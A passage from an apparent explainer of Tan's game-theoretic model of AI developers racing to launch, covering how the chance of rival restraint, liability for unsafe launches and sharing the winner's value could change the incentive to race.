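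Fear of a careless rival makes the problem worse by giving the developers most worried about catastrophe the strongest reason to race. If a developer believes its own launch would be ten percentage points safer than its rival's, going first is worth an extra 20 units when D is 200 and 100 when D is 1,000.

Tan's conclusion that even a frightening accident would not slow the race depends on the assumption that the rival will certainly launch. Suppose instead that if the first developer holds back, the rival launches with probability r, and otherwise nobody launches. The average loss from waiting is then 100 × r, so waiting beats leading whenever r is below 60%. If D is 1,000, waiting is better whenever r is below 92%. A larger danger encourages restraint once each side has some reason to think the other might hold back, which inspections and treaties could provide. Tan himself cites a 2025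 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

Governments could also change the payoffs. Tan suggests making developers liable for the full social cost of unsafe launches. No court could collect after an extinction, but Tan argues that liability would still deter careless launches, because developers can't know beforehand whether a failure would be small or total. The other suggestion is for the winner to share the AI's value with the follower. In the example above, with D at 200, promising the follower about 48% would remove any reason to launch at an expected loss. Each side would have to trust the other to hand over that share after winning.
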